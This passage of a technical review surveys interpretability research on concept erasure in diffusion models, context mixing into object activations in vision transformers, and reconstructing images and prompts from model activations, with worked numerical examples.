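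| Method | Object removed | Other objects kept | Styles kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCE (edits weights) | 94.3 | 39.4 | 34.7 |
| SPM (adds small adapters) | 71.3 | 90.8 | 81.7 |
| SalUn (edits selected weights) | 86.9 | 96.4 | 99.6 |
| SAeUron | 87.2 | 85.6 | 74.1 |
| SAEmnesia | 94.7 | 91.4 | 88.5 |
| G-SAE | 78.1 | 96.1 | 95.6 |
| G-SAE with patch replacement | 94.0 | 96.1 | 95.9 |

SAEmnesia and G-SAE are SAEs trained with labels to tie each object to a particular feature. UCE removed nearly every target but also destroyed most of the other objects and styles. Papers often rank methods by the average of the three scores, which can be misleading because a method that did nothing would average about 67 if the classifiers recognised everything, while UCE averages 56.

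The ranking also depends on the benchmark. *Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (Saha, Saha and colleagues, 2025) tested six methods with prompts for 79 everyday objects, alone or with a size, colour and material. The unedited model correctly produced about 92 percent of the concepts that the edits were meant to preserve. After the edits, this fell to between 53 and 68 percent. UCE did best and SPM was at or near the bottom, the reverse of their order in the table. The two tests used different prompts and versions of Stable Diffusion, so it isn't clear which difference changed the order.

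Erasing a concept did the most damage to similar concepts. For example, erasing "red car" also damaged "red bus". Attributes could also move to another object. When Saha and colleagues erased "couch" and asked for a blue couch and a potted plant, the plant could turn blue. *EMMA* (Wei, Nakashima and Garcia, 2025) compared five methods on 206 concepts and likewise found that most of them preserved similar concepts less well than random ones. Some methods also had the unrequested effect of making the people in the pictures more often male or white.

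Such effects are easy to miss when a test checks only a few unrelated concepts. In its main test of single characters, *Erasing Without Collateral Damage* (2026) erases Snoopy, Mickey and Spongebob and uses FID to measure how well it preserves Pikachu, "dog" and "legislator". FID compares sets of pictures as a whole, so it doesn't directly show whether a particular object is missing.

Neither of the larger object tests includes "person". Wei and colleagues explain that pictures of objects such as backpacks often include people, which makes it hard to judge whether removing "person" worked. The results of removal tests also depend on the prompts, and models can often still produce concepts that researchers have reported as erased.

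### Detecting the object and replacing its patches

Cassano and colleagues found that the three scores in the table can miss damage to the picture. When a method distorts a picture of a horse so badly that the classifier no longer recognises the horse, the picture counts as a successful removal. They used a vision-language model to check for visual artifacts and found them in 57 percent of SAeUron's pictures, compared with 2 percent of pictures generated without an edit. In a smaller sample, human raters saw artifacts in 91 percent of SAEmnesia's pictures, while the automatic judge flagged only 40 percent.

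The likely cause is the negative multiplier. At a typical strength, 28 percent of the values in SAeUron's edited activations fell outside the original range, and the shift was larger for some other SAEs. The later layers then processed activations unlike any they had received in training.

Cassano and colleagues used the SAE only to find the object. Wherever one of the object's features was active, they replaced the patch's entire activation with that of a random patch in the same picture where those features were inactive. This reduced SAeUron's artifact rate from 57 to 16 percent. Raters preferred the replacement to SAEmnesia in 75 percent of judgments, preferred SAEmnesia in 4 percent, and called the rest ties.

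SAeUron's artifact rate fell only from 57 to 53 percent for "dogs" and stayed at 31 percent for "humans". With an SAE for SDXL Turbo, a faster generator, replacement reduced artifacts from 61 to 8 percent, but the classifier still recognised the object in about 86 percent of the pictures. The best version in the table averages 95.3 percent, slightly above the 94.3 percent for SalUn, which doesn't use an SAE and preserved styles better. Cassano and several of the same colleagues also developed SAEmnesia, so the comparison is not independent.

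Patch replacement avoids the problem of isolating an object by discarding everything in the patch, including colour, texture and lighting, along with the part that represents the horse. Its success is evidence that SAE features can locate objects, but not that they separate an object from the other information in the same patch.

Replacing only the detected patches was often not enough either. With SAeUron's features, this removed the object in 49 percent of pictures. When Cassano and colleagues also replaced the patches right around them, it removed the object in 85 percent, but the share of pictures with the right style fell from 98 to 87 percent. The features may have missed the object's edges, or the surrounding patches may have contained enough information for later layers to restore the object.

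## How much of the scene an object's representation holds

The experiments with patch replacement suggested that the patches around an object may contain information about it. The activation at a car's patches can also contain information about the street. If it does, researchers could in principle reconstruct part of the street from the car's patches alone, but a direction they learn from those patches may then represent more than the car.

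### How the road gets into the car's activation

In a vision transformer, information moves between patches through attention. For each patch, an attention layer computes a score for every patch in the picture, including the patch itself, and converts the scores into weights that add up to 1. It then uses these weights to average the patches' activations and adds the result to the patch's existing activation.

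Suppose a picture has only two patches, one showing a car and the other a road, in the two-dimensional layer from the earlier sections. The car patch starts as (1, 0) and the road patch as (0.6, 0.8). A real layer first multiplies the activations by learned matrices, which this example leaves out. The scores for the car patch are then its dot products with itself and with the road patch, 1 and 0.6. The softmax function turns these into weights of

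*e*¹ / (*e*¹ + *e*⁰·⁶) ≈ 0.6 for the car and *e*⁰·⁶ / (*e*¹ + *e*⁰·⁶) ≈ 0.4 for the road,

and the new activation at the car patch is

(1, 0) + 0.6 × (1, 0) + 0.4 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.84, 0.32).

This activation is 1.6 units of car plus 0.4 units of road. The road's reading direction, (0, 1.25), gave 0 at this patch before the attention layer and now gives 0.4, although the patch shows no road. By the same calculation, the road patch now contains 1.6 units of road and 0.4 of car. If the second patch had been blank, with an activation of (0, 0), the car patch would have become (1.73, 0), with no road in it. The same car can therefore produce different activations in different surroundings.

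Convolutional networks mix information more gradually. Each unit takes input from only a small neighbourhood of the previous layer, but the neighbourhoods overlap, so the part of the picture that can affect a unit (its receptive field) grows with depth. *SegDAC* (2025), a reinforcement learning system, relies on mixing. It represents each object by the activations of the patches the object covers, because those activations already include context from the whole scene.

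### Guessing the scene from one object

In *Contextual Inference from Single Objects in Vision-Language Models*, Vilas, Schaumlöffel and Roig (2026) tested how much two models that answer questions about pictures, LLaVA and InternVL, can infer about a scene from a single object. They used 2,392 objects from photographs of eight kinds of scene, such as kitchens, bedrooms and coasts. Each model had to choose which of the eight the photograph showed, first seeing the whole photograph and then seeing it with everything except the object painted grey. Under the lenient score, an answer counts as correct if that kind of object appears in the chosen kind of scene anywhere in the dataset.

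| Scene correct, in percent | LLaVA | InternVL |
|---|---|---|
| Whole photograph | 96.2 | 97.0 |
| Object alone | 58.6 | 53.4 |
| Object alone, lenient | 85.5 | 84.7 |
| Name of the object, no picture, lenient | 90 | 95 |

Random guessing would give 12.5 percent on the strict score. Since the background was missing, most of the correct guesses must come from typical context, although an object's lighting or position in the frame can still reveal something about the original scene. The last row supports this, because the guesses were at least as plausible when Vilas and colleagues gave the models the object's name and replaced the picture with an uninformative average. The models also did better with objects that occur mostly in one kind of scene.

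Next, Vilas and colleagues measured how much the background had changed the object's activations. For each patch *p* that the object covers completely, they compared the activation in the two versions of the picture at every layer ℓ:

similarity(ℓ) = average over *p* of cos( *h*(*p*, ℓ, whole photograph), *h*(*p*, ℓ, object alone) ).

A similarity of 1 means the background did not change the activation's direction. In the two-patch example, the similarity would be about 0.99 because the road is a small part of the total. The averages were 0.57 for LLaVA and 0.68 for InternVL, so the background changed the direction considerably in both models. The similarity rose with depth in LLaVA and fell in InternVL.

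Objects with more stable activations led to more correct guesses about the scene, even after the researchers controlled for object size. They conclude that these objects carry scene information of their own. But the models also named these objects correctly more often, so being easy to recognise may explain both the stable activations and the correct guesses.

An object's patches can contain information related to the name of its scene even when the scene is not in the picture. Vilas and colleagues took the pictures with a grey background and multiplied the patch activations by the matrix that the model uses to choose its next word, which gives each patch a score for words such as "kitchen". They compared the correct scene's score when the model answered correctly with its score when the model answered wrongly. The score was higher for correct answers in 67 percent of comparisons for LLaVA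 and 63 percent for InternVL in the first layer, and in about 80 percent for both in later layers. So reading "kitchen" from the patches of a stove does not establish that the network took it from the rest of the photograph.

### Two explanations and a test

If someone reads "street" from the patches of a car, it may thus be input context or typical context. The two explanations make different predictions when the surroundings change:

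| Picture | Scene at the car's patches, from input context | Scene at the car's patches, from typical context |
|---|---|---|
| Car on a street | street | street |
| Car on a grey background | plain grey | street |
| Car pasted into a kitchen | kitchen | street |

The car in a kitchen is the most informative case, provided the car's pixels stay the same. A real activation may well contain both kinds of context, and the test would then show how much of each it contains.

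Meivar and Avidan (2026), in *Object-Only Is Not Context-Free*, carried out most of this test on ten image encoders, networks that turn pictures into activations. They averaged the activations inside an object's outline to get one vector for the object, then searched about 845,000 other objects for the most similar vector. The search succeeded if it returned an object of the same category. They first painted everything outside the outline grey, then uncovered rings of increasing width around the object, and finally showed the whole picture. Since the average always covered the same area, any change in the vector had to come from outside the object. These are the success rates for five of the encoders, in percent:

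| Encoder | Whole picture | Object only | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2-G | 88.2 | 59.3 | 67 |
| ConvNeXt-L | 68.2 | 45.0 | 66 |
| ViT-L | 75.1 | 44.2 | 59 |
| SigLIP2-L | 81.2 | 40.7 | 50 |
| EVA-02-MIM | 66.3 | 18.5 | 28 |

ConvNeXt-L is a convolutional network without attention, so wide receptive fields are enough to cause the effect. The size of the object mattered more than the type of network. Averaged over all ten encoders, the search kept 20 percent of its success rate for the smallest third of objects and 80 percent for the largest third.

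A lower success rate doesn't by itself show what the vector contains, because the background may have been a useful clue to the category, or the grey that replaced it may have distorted the activations. Meivar and Avidan looked at the objects in DINOv2-G for which the search failed only when the background was missing. Without the background, the average cosine between these objects' vectors and their own category fell from 0.65 to 0.29. Their average cosine with objects of any category was 0.31 when those objects had plain backgrounds and 0.28 when they had cluttered ones. A third of the failed searches returned a kite, a category with some of the plainest backgrounds in the dataset. Most objects don't typically have a blank background, so this is evidence that the vectors contained information about the actual surroundings. However, the difference between 0.31 and 0.28 is small, and "plain"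 is a very coarse description of a scene.

When the researchers blurred the background instead of painting it grey, DINOv2-G kept 76 percent of its success rate. It kept only 63 percent when they shuffled the background's pixels, which preserves the colours but destroys the layout. The rough layout of the scene had apparently reached the object's activations and helped the search.

Finally, Meivar and Avidan pasted objects from another dataset into random real scenes. The success rate fell for all ten encoders, to between 60 and 94 percent of its original value. This corresponds to the car in the kitchen, except that they measured how much worse the search became and did not try to identify the new scene from the object's vector. The result shows that the activation depends on the scene, but not how much of a kitchen someone could recover from that activation.

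### The same test within one object

A linear probe can often predict the colour of a bird's wing from the patches that show its head, either because attention has carried the wing's colour to those patches or because birds with black heads tend to have black wings. In *Metonymy in vision models undermines attention-based interpretability*, Aniraj, Dantas and colleagues (2026) separated these two explanations for parts of a single object.

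To find out which, they compared two ways to get activations for each part. In the first, the network processed the whole picture, and they then averaged the activations of the part's patches. In the second, they blocked attention between parts in every layer, so nothing could pass from the wing to the head. They then measured specificity, which is how much better probes predict a part's attributes from that part than from the other parts. The score is a difference in average precision, an accuracy measure that runs from 0 to 1.

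For DINOv3, specificity on photographs of faces was 0.036 with normal attention and 0.266 with attention blocked. With normal attention, the wrong part of a face was almost as informative as the right one, and most of that information came from mixing. On birds, specificity was 0.019 with normal attention and only 0.070 with attention blocked. The remaining overlap on birds probably comes from real correlations between the colours of different parts. One of the two procedures also appears to summarise a part by averaging its patches and the other by using a separate token, which may account for some of the gap.

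This test could also work for cars and streets. Researchers would block attention to the background, then check whether a probe could still identify the street from the car's patches. If it could, the information must have come from the car itself. Any additional accuracy with normal attention would come from the input context. However, a network that has never run with blocked attention may process the car abnormally.

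### Objects in unusual scenes

The studies so far examined the object's activations. In *How Far Is Too Far?*, Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026) instead measured how the surroundings affect a network's answer. They erased the main object from photographs, filled the gap, and pasted in other objects to make 953,862 pictures. To measure how well an object fitted a background, they compared its class with the class of the object originally there. They treated two classes as close if image classifiers use similar weights to recognise them.

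Accuracy fell steadily with distance in all 35 networks tested, by about 9 to 19 percentage points between the best-fitting and worst-fitting objects. The average drop was 14.5 points, or 9.9 after adjusting for differences in size, position, background and individual cut-outs. Six representative networks, given only the background, named the missing object correctly in 13.3 percent of cases on average, compared with 0.1 percent for guessing among 1,000 classes.

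The decline was an average over many backgrounds. For some, mostly scenes with human-made surroundings, accuracy rose as the objects became less fitting. The curves also looked different when Bersch and colleagues measured distance by the meanings of the class names. "Less fitting" here therefore means visually unlike the original object to a classifier, and a person would not necessarily find such an object strange.

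When a network gives a wrong answer, its activations may still represent the object and not only the scene. Bersch and colleagues applied the final classifier of the vision transformer ViT-B/16 to each patch separately. In many clear successes, the object's class had spread by the last layer to most of the grid, including patches that showed only background. In some failures, a compact group of patches still indicated the right object, but the network gave another answer. The right class was among the network's top five in 98.7 percent of these failures. A rule that used the compactness of the patches to choose between the top two classes corrected 4,277 of them and made 456 correct answers wrong, although the researchers chose the rule's settings on the same pictures.

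### Where a concept is readable and what caused it

Because information moves between patches, a map of where "car" is readable may not show where the car is. Schaffer, Manor and Michaeli (2026), in *The Explainability Illusion*, tested this by applying each network's own output stage to its patches, as Bersch and colleagues had done. The object's class scored higher on the object's patches than on the background in about 98 percent of photographs for most versions of ViT-B/16, but in only 2 percent for a version of CLIP with the same patch size. A few ordinary classifiers that classified pictures accurately also had reversed maps, including a ViT-B/16 trained with a different optimisation method (6.4 percent).

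Schaffer and colleagues proved that a reversed map need not be a defect. They constructed a one-layer attention network that can compute the same optimal answer with different weights. Suppose a picture has ten patches, and the evidence for "car" is 10 at the car's patch and 1 at each of the others, for a total of 19. One set of weights gives each patch the total plus its own evidence, which is 29 for the car and 20 for the background. Another set gives each patch the total minus its own evidence, which is 9 for the car and 18 for the background. The network's answer depends only on the total, so it is the same in both cases, and training on the answers can't favour one set over the other.

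These maps use the network's own class directions, so a probe trained on labelled patches could still find the car in CLIP by learning a different direction.

SAE features can have the same problem. Han, Kim and Kwak (2025), in *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision*, found a feature in CLIP that they named "Despair". In one picture it was most active on a patch of floor, but its activity there came from spilled pills elsewhere. Their method, causal feature explanation, starts from the feature's value at one patch and works backwards through the layers. At each step, it divides the value among the inputs that contributed to it, until every patch of the original picture has a share.

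To check these shares, Han and colleagues started with a blank picture and added patches of the original picture one at a time. The feature's value recovered faster when they added the patches with the largest shares first than when they started with the patches where the feature was most active. This supports the method, though a mostly blank picture is an unusual input for the network.

The researchers inspected 100 features per layer by hand and counted those that were active in a different place from their apparent cause. They found few before layer 9, and the share peaked at about 14 percent in layer 22. The abstract's claim that the two kinds of map "frequently diverge" is stronger than this count supports. For most features, the place of activity was a reasonable guide to the cause. The exceptions in late layers tended to be abstract concepts, such as "three" or "knight in armour".

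### A "car" direction from ordinary photographs

Training on outlines helped Fong and Vedaldi separate wheels from roads. Outlines are less effective after the network has mixed information from different parts of the image, because the activation inside a wheel's outline already contains some information about the road.

In the two-patch example, the direction we get depends on which activation we subtract. Suppose that 90 percent of cars are next to a road and the rest are next to a blank patch. The average activation at the car patches contains 1.61 units of car and 0.36 of road. If we subtract the activation of a blank patch in a blank picture, (0, 0), the difference is a direction that adds 0.22 units of road for every unit of car. If we instead subtract the road patches from the car patches in the same photographs, the difference is 1.2 units of car and −1.2 of road, so adding a unit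 of car removes a unit of road. Either difference could be mistaken for "the car direction", but neither isolates the car.

A better training set would show the same cars in many different scenes, so that no scene is more common with a car than without one. Averaging would then largely cancel the input context. Pasting cars into other photographs could do this. The edges and lighting may look wrong, though, so the resulting direction should be tested on real photographs of cars in unusual places.

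Using varied scenes would not remove the typical context that the network itself adds. If the network activates "street" whenever it recognises a car, even on a grey background, then "street" is part of the change a car causes and so part of the car's writing direction. Erasing that direction would also remove some of the "street" activation.

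## Reconstructing images and text from activations

A probe can test whether a car's activation contains information about the street, but only about properties that someone has chosen and labelled. Inversion is more open-ended because it reconstructs a whole picture or text from the activation. Researchers either search for an input that produces the activation or train a second network to predict the input from that activation.

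### Search and decoding

Mahendran and Vedaldi published the search method for convolutional networks in 2015. It starts with an arbitrary picture, such as random noise, and repeatedly changes the pixels so that the picture's activation gets closer to the target. Shu (2026), in *From Preimage Search to Source-Grounded Feature Inversion*, writes the general form as

*z*\* = arg min over *z* of [ *d*(*H*(*z*), *H*(*x*)) + *R*(*z*) ].

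Here *x* is the original picture, *H*(*x*) is its activation in the chosen layer, *z* is the candidate and *d* measures the distance between two activations. *R* is a regulariser, a penalty for pictures that look unnatural, for example because neighbouring pixels differ too much.

The regulariser *R* matters because many pictures can have the same activation. In the two-dimensional layer from the earlier sections, a car adds (1, 0), a road adds (0.6, 0.8) and a tree adds (−0.6, 0.8). One unit of car and one of road give (1.6, 0.8), but so do 2.2 units of car and one of tree. Both match the target exactly, so the result depends on *R*. If *R* penalises the total number of units, the search returns the picture with the road, which has 2 units rather than 3.2, even if the photograph showed a tree.

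Dosovitskiy and Brox trained a decoder instead in 2016. A decoder *D* takes an activation and outputs a picture, and training minimises

*L* = average of |*x* − *D*(*H*(*x*))|²

over many photographs. Once trained, it needs only one pass per picture, whereas the search starts afresh each time. With this loss, the best possible decoder returns the average of all the pictures that share an activation, weighted by how common they are. If half of them have a road in the background and half have trees, it returns a blurred mixture of the two. The result therefore depends on the decoder's training pictures as well as on the activation.

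### Reconstruction from a whole layer

Allakhverdov, Tarasov and colleagues (2025), in *Image Reconstruction as a Tool for Feature Analysis*, compared two families of vision transformers by training decoders on 115,000 photographs to reconstruct images from the models' activations. SigLIP was trained only to match pictures with captions, while SigLIP2 was also trained to write captions and predict masked parts of pictures. The researchers scored each reconstruction by running it and the original through an image encoder and measuring the cosine similarity of the results. SigLIP2's activations gave better reconstructions at all four resolutions tested, whether the encoder used for scoring was CLIP or SigLIP2 itself. The training task probably explains much of the difference, although the two families were also trained on different selections of data.

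For a photograph of 224 × 224 pixels, these networks produce 14 × 14 activations of 768 numbers each, or 150,528 numbers in total. The photograph also has 150,528 colour values, three per pixel. The counts match at the other resolutions too, because each patch of 16 × 16 pixels has 768 colour values. The layer can therefore hold the entire picture, so a good reconstruction from all its activations is unsurprising. Reconstructing a street this way shows that the layer as a whole contains information about the street, but doesn't show that the representation of the car does.

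Allakhverdov and colleagues also edited activations before decoding them. They took photographs and copies with red and blue swapped, and fitted a single matrix that maps each patch's activation in the original to its activation in the copy. When they applied this matrix to the activations of new photographs, the decoded images showed the same scenes with red and blue swapped. A second matrix, fitted to pairs of grey and colour photographs, turned grey grass green and gave sky and skin plausible colours.

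A grey photograph doesn't record the hue of the grass, so the green must have come from a learned association between grass and green in the encoder, the matrix or the decoder. The method worked well for things that nearly always have the same colour. But a car could be red or blue, so a plausible colour could easily be wrong. A decoder that adds a plausible street could likewise add the wrong one.

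### Reconstruction from noisy activations

Inversion can work even when the activation is very noisy. In *Readout Representation*, Onoo, Nagano and Kamitani (2025) added random noise to activations and then searched for the original input. They measured the disturbance as 1 minus the correlation between the original and noisy activations. In the lower layers of VGG19, an image classifier, the search still recovered photographs closely at a disturbance of 0.7 (a correlation of 0.3), where the noise has about ten times the variance of the original activation.

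Images can be reconstructed from noisy activations because the activations are redundant. One of the VGG19 layers that Onoo and colleagues used produces about 800,000 numbers for a photograph with about 150,000 colour values. Because so many of these numbers depend on the same few pixels, noise that varies independently from number to number largely averages out. They illustrated this with 100 simulated neurons that all respond to a single quantity. Many different noisy patterns across the neurons led back to the same value.

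The results varied more for text. In the lower layers of BERT and of OPT-350m, another language model, recovery was nearly perfect at distances up to 0.7. In GPT-2 it was much less accurate, though still well above chance for most levels of noise.

When Onoo and colleagues used pictures of random pixels instead of photographs, the search failed if the activations were disturbed at all, possibly because it favoured natural-looking pictures. That preference would help with photographs and hurt with random pixels. They report that their findings also hold without it, so it can't explain all of the recovery from noisy activations. But any such preference adds content to the reconstruction that doesn't come from the activation.

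### Recovering text exactly

In 2023, Morris and colleagues published two influential methods for reconstructing text, neither of which guarantees an exact result. One starts with a guess at the text behind an embedding and revises it to bring its embedding closer to the original. The other trains a network to reconstruct a prompt from a language model's next-token probabilities.

Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) prove in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* that, with probability 1, a transformer that processes text from left to right has a different activation at the last token for every possible prompt. A function is injective if different inputs always give different outputs.

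The proof starts with two different prompts, *s* and *s*′, and treats the distance between their activations as a function of the network's weights θ:

*h*(θ) = |*r*(*s*; θ) − *r*(*s*′; θ)|²,

where *r* is the activation at the last token. If every step of the network is smooth in a strict sense (real-analytic), then so is *h*. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume, like a curve drawn on a plane. Nikolaou and colleagues rule out the first case by constructing weights that give the two prompts different activations. Random starting weights then have probability zero of landing exactly on the curve. They also prove that gradient descent doesn't move the weights onto it in any finite number of steps. Because the vocabulary and the maximum length are finite, the result extends to all pairs of prompts at once.

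The theorem assumes that the starting weights come from a continuous distribution and that each training step has a size between 0 and 1. It also assumes that the nonlinear functions are smooth, which rules out ReLU, the function that sets negative values to zero. A model's designer can still break injectivity on purpose, for example by giving two tokens identical embeddings. The theorem covers text, and Nikolaou and colleagues leave vision transformers as an open problem.

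They also searched real models for pairs of prompts with the same activation. Among 100,000 prompts, which make about 5 billion pairs, they found none. In Llama 3.1 8B, the smallest distance between two activations was 0.001 in the first layer and 0.62 in the last, far above their threshold of 0.000001 for a match. They then added every possible next token to each of the ten prompts with the closest activations. This gave more than 343 billion pairs per model, and none matched.

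The SIPIT algorithm recovers a prompt one token at a time. The activation at the first position depends only on the first token, so SIPIT tries tokens until one reproduces that activation. It keeps this token and repeats the search at each later position. In GPT-2 Small, it recovered all 100 test prompts of 20 tokens without error, in an average of 28 seconds. Trying tokens in random order took more than an hour.

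SIPIT needs the activation at every position, which makes the task much easier than readers might expect from the theorem. The algorithm uses each activation to identify only one new token, because it has already recovered the earlier ones. Nikolaou and colleagues leave open how to recover a prompt efficiently from the last activation alone.

The theorem also treats activations as exact real numbers, but computers store them with limited precision. GPT-2 Small accepts up to 1,024 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,257, so specifying a full-length prompt takes about 16,000 bits. The model's activation at the last token consists of 768 numbers, or 12,288 bits at 16 bits per number. At that precision, some prompts must share an activation, although nearly all full-length prompts are meaningless strings of tokens.

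### Present in principle, recoverable in practice

Badger (2026), in *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language*, tested how much text a trained decoder can recover from the last token's activation alone. He kept three language models fixed and trained a decoder for each on text from the web. These are the shares of tokens that the decoders recovered, in percent:

| Model | 16 tokens | 64 tokens | 256 tokens | 512 tokens |
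|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT large | 40.2 | 11.6 | 6.6 | 6.0 |
| Llama, about 1 billion weights | 34.8 | 11.2 | 6.0 | 5.3 |
| Qwen 3, 0.6 billion weights | 35.7 | 12.7 | 6.6 | 5.6 |

For comparison, a decoder for a small untrained network recovered 4.7 percent of 512-token texts. Part of every score presumably comes from guessing common words. The decoder for BERT also did better on mathematical web pages, where it recovered 72.3 percent of the tokens in the shortest texts. Badger had expected this because such text is less varied, so it is easier to guess and to compress.

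A single activation can hold far more than these scores suggest. Badger trained networks specifically to store a 256-token text in one activation and reproduce it, and the networks recovered 95 to almost 100 percent of the tokens. Ordinary language models don't learn to do this, since predicting the next token usually requires only a few of the earlier ones.

These results are consistent with the theorem, because two activations can differ by an amount that identifies the text in principle but is too small for a decoder to learn to use with a realistic amount of training. Badger defines invertibility by such a limit, about 24 hours on one H100 processor. A decoder can therefore fail even when the activations contain the information, so its failure is only weak evidence that the information is absent. Injectivity is also weak evidence that anyone can retrieve the information.

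A single dot product is enough for injectivity. A randomly chosen vector is almost never exactly perpendicular to the difference between two prompts' activations, so its dot products with the two activations almost always differ. Since the number of prompts is finite, almost every vector distinguishes all of them. One dot product, known to enough decimal places, would then identify the entire prompt, although in practice nobody could recover the prompt from it.

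### What an isolated concept leaves out

An isolated concept has to be an exception to this rule. Its coefficient must be the same for every scene with the same amount of the concept, since otherwise it also measures something else. The car-and-road layer shows the difference between an isolated coefficient and one that isn't:

| Picture | Activation | Dot product with (1, −0.75) | Dot product with (1, 0) |
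|---|---|---|---|
| Car alone | (1, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| Car and 1 unit of road | (1.6, 0.8) | 1 | 1.6 |
| Car and 2 units of road | (2.2, 1.6) | 1 | 2.2 |

The car's reading direction, (1, −0.75), gives 1 in all three cases, so no decoder can use it to determine whether there was a road. The other direction contains information about the road only because it fails to isolate the car. Reconstructing the actual street from a "car" coefficient would be evidence that the coefficient represents more than cars.

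Multiplying the coefficient by the car's writing direction adds no information about the rest of the scene. The result has as many numbers as a full activation, but it is the same vector for every picture with one unit of car. A decoder given that vector must return the same picture each time unless it includes a random step, in which case any differences between its pictures come from that step.

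Suppose that 70 percent of the cars in a collection are on streets, 20 percent are in car parks and 10 percent are in showrooms. If the amount of car doesn't depend on the scene, then for any coefficient *c*

P(street | *c*) = P(street | car) = 0.7.

A decoder that always draws a street, and never a car park or a showroom, is right for 70 percent of the photographs without any information from the activation about the scene. It is more accurate than a decoder that draws each kind of scene as often as it occurs, which is right 0.7² + 0.2² + 0.1² = 54 percent of the time, and than one trained on squared error, which returns a mixture of all three kinds.

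In real photographs, the amount of car may depend on the scene. If showroom pictures tend to be close-ups, a high coefficient suggests a showroom. But that inference still only recovers typical context, because it relies on how photographers usually take such pictures. Two photographs with equal amounts of car have the same coefficient, even if one was taken in a showroom and the other on a street.

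### Comparing with the word "car"

A suitable control is a decoder that receives only the word "car". It should have the same design and training photographs as the decoder under test, so that it can learn the same associations. If both draw the correct scene for 70 percent of new photographs, there is no evidence that the activation contributed anything. If the control stays at 70 percent and the decoder with the activation reaches 85 percent, the activation has halved the error rate.

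Accuracy can miss information that is too weak to change the best guess. For example, a coefficient might divide the photographs into two equal groups. In one group, 80 percent of the cars are on streets, 10 percent in car parks and 10 percent in showrooms. In the other, the shares are 60, 30 and 10 percent. "Street" is the best guess in both groups, so accuracy stays at 70 percent even though the coefficient is informative.

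It is more sensitive to have each decoder assign probabilities to the scenes and to compare their average log loss,

−log₂ *P*(correct scene).

With only the word, the lowest possible average is 1.16 bits. With the coefficient from this example, it is 1.11 bits. The coefficient therefore adds an average of 0.05 bits of information about the scene.

The word-only control is suitable for testing an isolated "car" coefficient, but too weak for testing the full activation of a car's patches. Those patches may represent a sports car, and sports cars may be more common in showrooms, so the decoder could do better than this control without any information from the background. A stricter control would use the activation of the same car on a grey background. Vilas and colleagues used a control like the word-only one when they gave models just an object's name.

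It also helps to train on the usual mix of photographs but test on equal numbers of streets, car parks and showrooms. A model that always draws a street then has 33 percent accuracy instead of 70. Adding photographs of cars in unlikely places, such as kitchens, would make the test stricter.

### Pictures optimised for a class

A related method, class visualisation, produces typical context without any original photograph. The search has no target activation and instead maximises the network's score for a class:

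*z*\* = arg max over *z* of [ *S*(*z*) − *R*(*z*) ],

where *S* might be the score for "dumbbell". Google researchers published the best-known example in 2015. They started from random noise and changed it until an image classifier was confident that it showed a dumbbell. The resulting pictures did contain dumbbells, but with muscular arms attached. The researchers suggested that the network might never have seen a dumbbell without an arm holding it.

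The arms most likely came from the weights of the classifier, which had learned to use arms as evidence for dumbbells. There was no input photograph to supply them, and no decoder that could have learned them from its training pictures. The regulariser only favoured smooth, natural-looking images, which doesn't explain why arms in particular appeared.

The difference of means has the same flaw in the car-and-road layer. It scores a road almost as highly as a car, so a search for the highest score would add roads almost as readily as cars. With the car's reading direction, adding a road wouldn't raise the score. An arm or a road in an optimised picture can therefore mean that the network's score doesn't isolate the class.

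### Decoding an edited activation

Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026), in *From Activation to Intervention*, use a decoder to find out what an SAE feature represents. They change the feature in the activations of one photograph, decode the result, and compare it with the reconstruction of the unedited activations. If *z* is the amount of the feature in a patch and *w* is its dictionary vector, the edited activation is

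*h*′ = *h* + (γ − 1) *z* *w*.

Setting γ = 1 changes nothing, γ = 0 removes the feature, and γ > 1 strengthens it. The edit applies only to the patches where the feature is most active. Gu and colleagues add the change to the original activation *h* because replacing *h* with the SAE's reconstruction would introduce errors unrelated to the edited feature.

In one experiment with photographs of cars, strengthening a feature made the headlights taller and brighter, while the rest of the scene stayed largely the same. The feature belonged to an extra token that summarises the whole picture. The decoder can't use this token, so the researchers strengthened the feature indirectly, by changing a combination of patch features that influenced it.

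Gu and colleagues tested whether such pictures help people and machines interpret features. They gave an OpenAI language model examples with high and low activation, with or without the edited reconstructions, and asked it to predict which of two new photographs would activate a feature more. The reconstructions raised accuracy in seven of eight comparisons, by 0.4 to 1.8 percentage points, and lowered it by 0.7 points in the eighth. On car photographs with DINOv3, accuracy rose from 73.2 to 74.3 percent.

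To check whether the edits had changed the features as intended, the researchers ran the edited reconstructions through the encoder again. The feature had changed in the right direction in 64.4 percent of cases for patch features and 87.0 percent for features of the summary token. Errors in either the SAE or the decoder could cause the failures.

The scene around the headlights remained in the picture because *h* still contained it. The experiment provides evidence about what the feature adds to a picture, but no evidence that the feature itself contains the scene. To test whether it does, researchers would have to decode *z* *w* without *h*, for features from many different photographs, and compare the results with the word-only control. A meaningless picture would be hard to interpret, because the decoder would be receiving activations unlike any in its training.

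### Inversion that uses the original photograph

Shu's own method, source-grounded feature inversion, is designed to show what a chosen feature extracted from one known photograph, without searching for a matching input. It first runs the photograph through the network. It then works backwards from the feature to a picture, layer by layer, using the network's derivatives at that photograph. At each step, two linear corrections, fitted in advance on other inputs, turn the derivatives into estimates of the earlier activations.

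The original photograph strongly influences the result through the derivatives. For example, suppose a feature is the product of two inputs, *f* = *x*₁*x*₂. The inputs (2, 3) and (1, 6) both give 6, so the feature's value can't distinguish them. But the derivatives with respect to *x*₁ and *x*₂ are (3, 2) in the first case and (6, 1) in the second, which is enough to work out the inputs exactly.

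The result depends on both the feature and the photograph, so a street in such a picture doesn't show that the feature alone contained the street. In one of Shu's controls, replacing the derivatives with those from a different photograph shifted the result toward that photograph. In another, setting the feature value to zero gave an empty picture, so the method doesn't simply copy the photograph. Shu explicitly doesn't present the result as a reconstruction of the input from the feature.

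The method may still be useful for finding candidates to test. *How Do Deep Networks Encode and Selectively Use Information?* (Shu, 2026) uses inversion only to suggest hypotheses and relies on direct measurements and interventions for evidence. In one experiment, Shu changed the background texture in bird photographs and divided a layer's units into four separate groups. Each group's response to a photograph matched the remaining units' response to that photograph more closely than their response to other photographs with the same change. Information about a particular background can therefore be spread across a layer, so a decoder may be able to recover some of it from many subsets of units.

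## Describing an activation in words and rebuilding it

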